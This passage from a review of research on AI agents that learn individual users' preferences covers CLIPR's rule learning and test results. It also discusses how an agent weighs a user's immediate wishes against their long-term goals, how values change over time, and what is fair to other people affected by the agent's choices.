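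CLIPR can correct some of these errors because the user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy falls unusually far below its average, CLIPR decides whether to ask another question. It adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check blocked 25 of 33 proposed changes, and accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without it.

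In three tests with simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred option 83% of the time for kitchen requests, 48% for tidying a house and 67% for fetching objects. GATE, which interviews people but works from the transcript, scored 64%, 34% and 60%. Many of CLIPR's rules also worked when a different language model used them.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections to the agent's output. Some test requests resembled those in the samples, while others involved new objects or social situations, or were set outside the kitchen.

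| Preferred option chosen | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

CLIPR was clearly better than both on familiar requests. On unfamiliar ones, only its lead over CIPHER was statistically significant. Explicit rules therefore carried over to new situations, but the study doesn't show that they did so better than the conversation they came from. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort to use, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

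The preferences that carried over were for cold drinks or healthy food. Hyk and Saisubramanian didn't test whether a rule about family, learned from a refused gym session, would help with a job offer. They leave to future work more complex preferences that depend on conditions, such as "time with my son comes before exercise, unless he is away."

### What someone wants tonight and what they want in the long run

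An agent may understand a user well and still not know which of their wishes to follow. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who lists several things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, their interests, or values. These can conflict. A tired user who wants to get fitter may tell the agent to cancel a session, even though their long-term goal is to go.

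Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent and the user can weigh the short and long term together, so the agent doesn't have to either give in to every passing wish or overrule the user for their own good. They deliberately don't decide which should win. The agent can make this easier by asking ahead of time. On a calm Sunday, the user could decide whether they want a shorter workout or no reminder at all on days when they don't feel like exercising. If they don't feel like it on Tuesday, the agent would then be following the user's own policy.

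This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the user may reject the policy on Tuesday, and there is no neutral way to choose between the two decisions. The agent should at least record them separately. The user's stated wants can guide which goals the agent supports, and their usual behavior can help it predict which plans will work.

### Whether an agent needs values at all

For a narrow task like choosing a gym, knowing a person's preferences is probably enough. CLIPR handled unfamiliar requests without any theory of values. Knowing a person's values becomes useful when a new situation shares few features with the old ones, as when the son goes to camp.

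The name of a value is often too vague to help, as the 12 features behind "respect" show. Values can also conflict. Chen's dissertation describes Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. Most people care to some degree about both values in a conflict, so the agent needs to know which one they put first and when. It can learn part of that from a statement like "Time with my son matters more than the gym", but not from "I value family".

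### When the person changes

Fixed rules and a fixed θ will eventually be wrong for someone who changes. Chen notes that adults' values are relatively stable, so many apparent changes of value are probably changes of circumstance. When the son is fifteen and out most evenings, the user may love him as much as ever but now be free to go to the gym at seven. An agent that had stored the bedtime as a separate fact could delete it without changing its record of what the user values.

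A person's view of what a value requires can change much faster, as it did for some of Blair and colleagues' participants during a conversation of about 15 minutes. CLIPR isn't designed for this, since it assumes stable preferences and revises its rules to fix misunderstandings. Its check could block a correct update. Suppose the user has judged eight decisions under an old preference and two under a new one. A rule that fits the new preference would match two of those judgments, while the old rule would match eight, so CLIPR would keep the old rule. The agent could avoid this by asking whether the user's preference has changed and, if so, testing the new rule only on decisions made after the change.

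### When other people bear the cost

Learning one person's values doesn't show what is fair to others. If the agent keeps every evening free for the user's son, the user's partner may have to do all the evening errands and a colleague may have to take the late shifts, though neither has told the agent anything. Chen and colleagues limit their work to what the individual user needs and leave out which values society should build into AI. That limit is reasonable for an agent that plans exercise but less so for one that also arranges shifts and shares out chores.

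A self-driving car whose model predicts its owner's choices perfectly could still put pedestrians at unacceptable risk. Jeon and colleagues suggest that designers may need to limit what such a car can learn from its user, and they regard how to combine several people's preferences fairly as an open problem. Wolff and colleagues also plan to prevent users from changing some of their agent's knowledge, for safety.

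Separate models of each person can help with that problem. Blair and colleagues point out that a single model trained on everyone's feedback hides the trade-offs it makes between people and can suppress minority views. With a model for each person, the trade-off becomes an explicit choice that someone still has to make, such as giving priority to whoever would be worst off. For the evening errands, the agent could point out that the plan leaves them all to the partner and suggest that the user and partner agree on it first.
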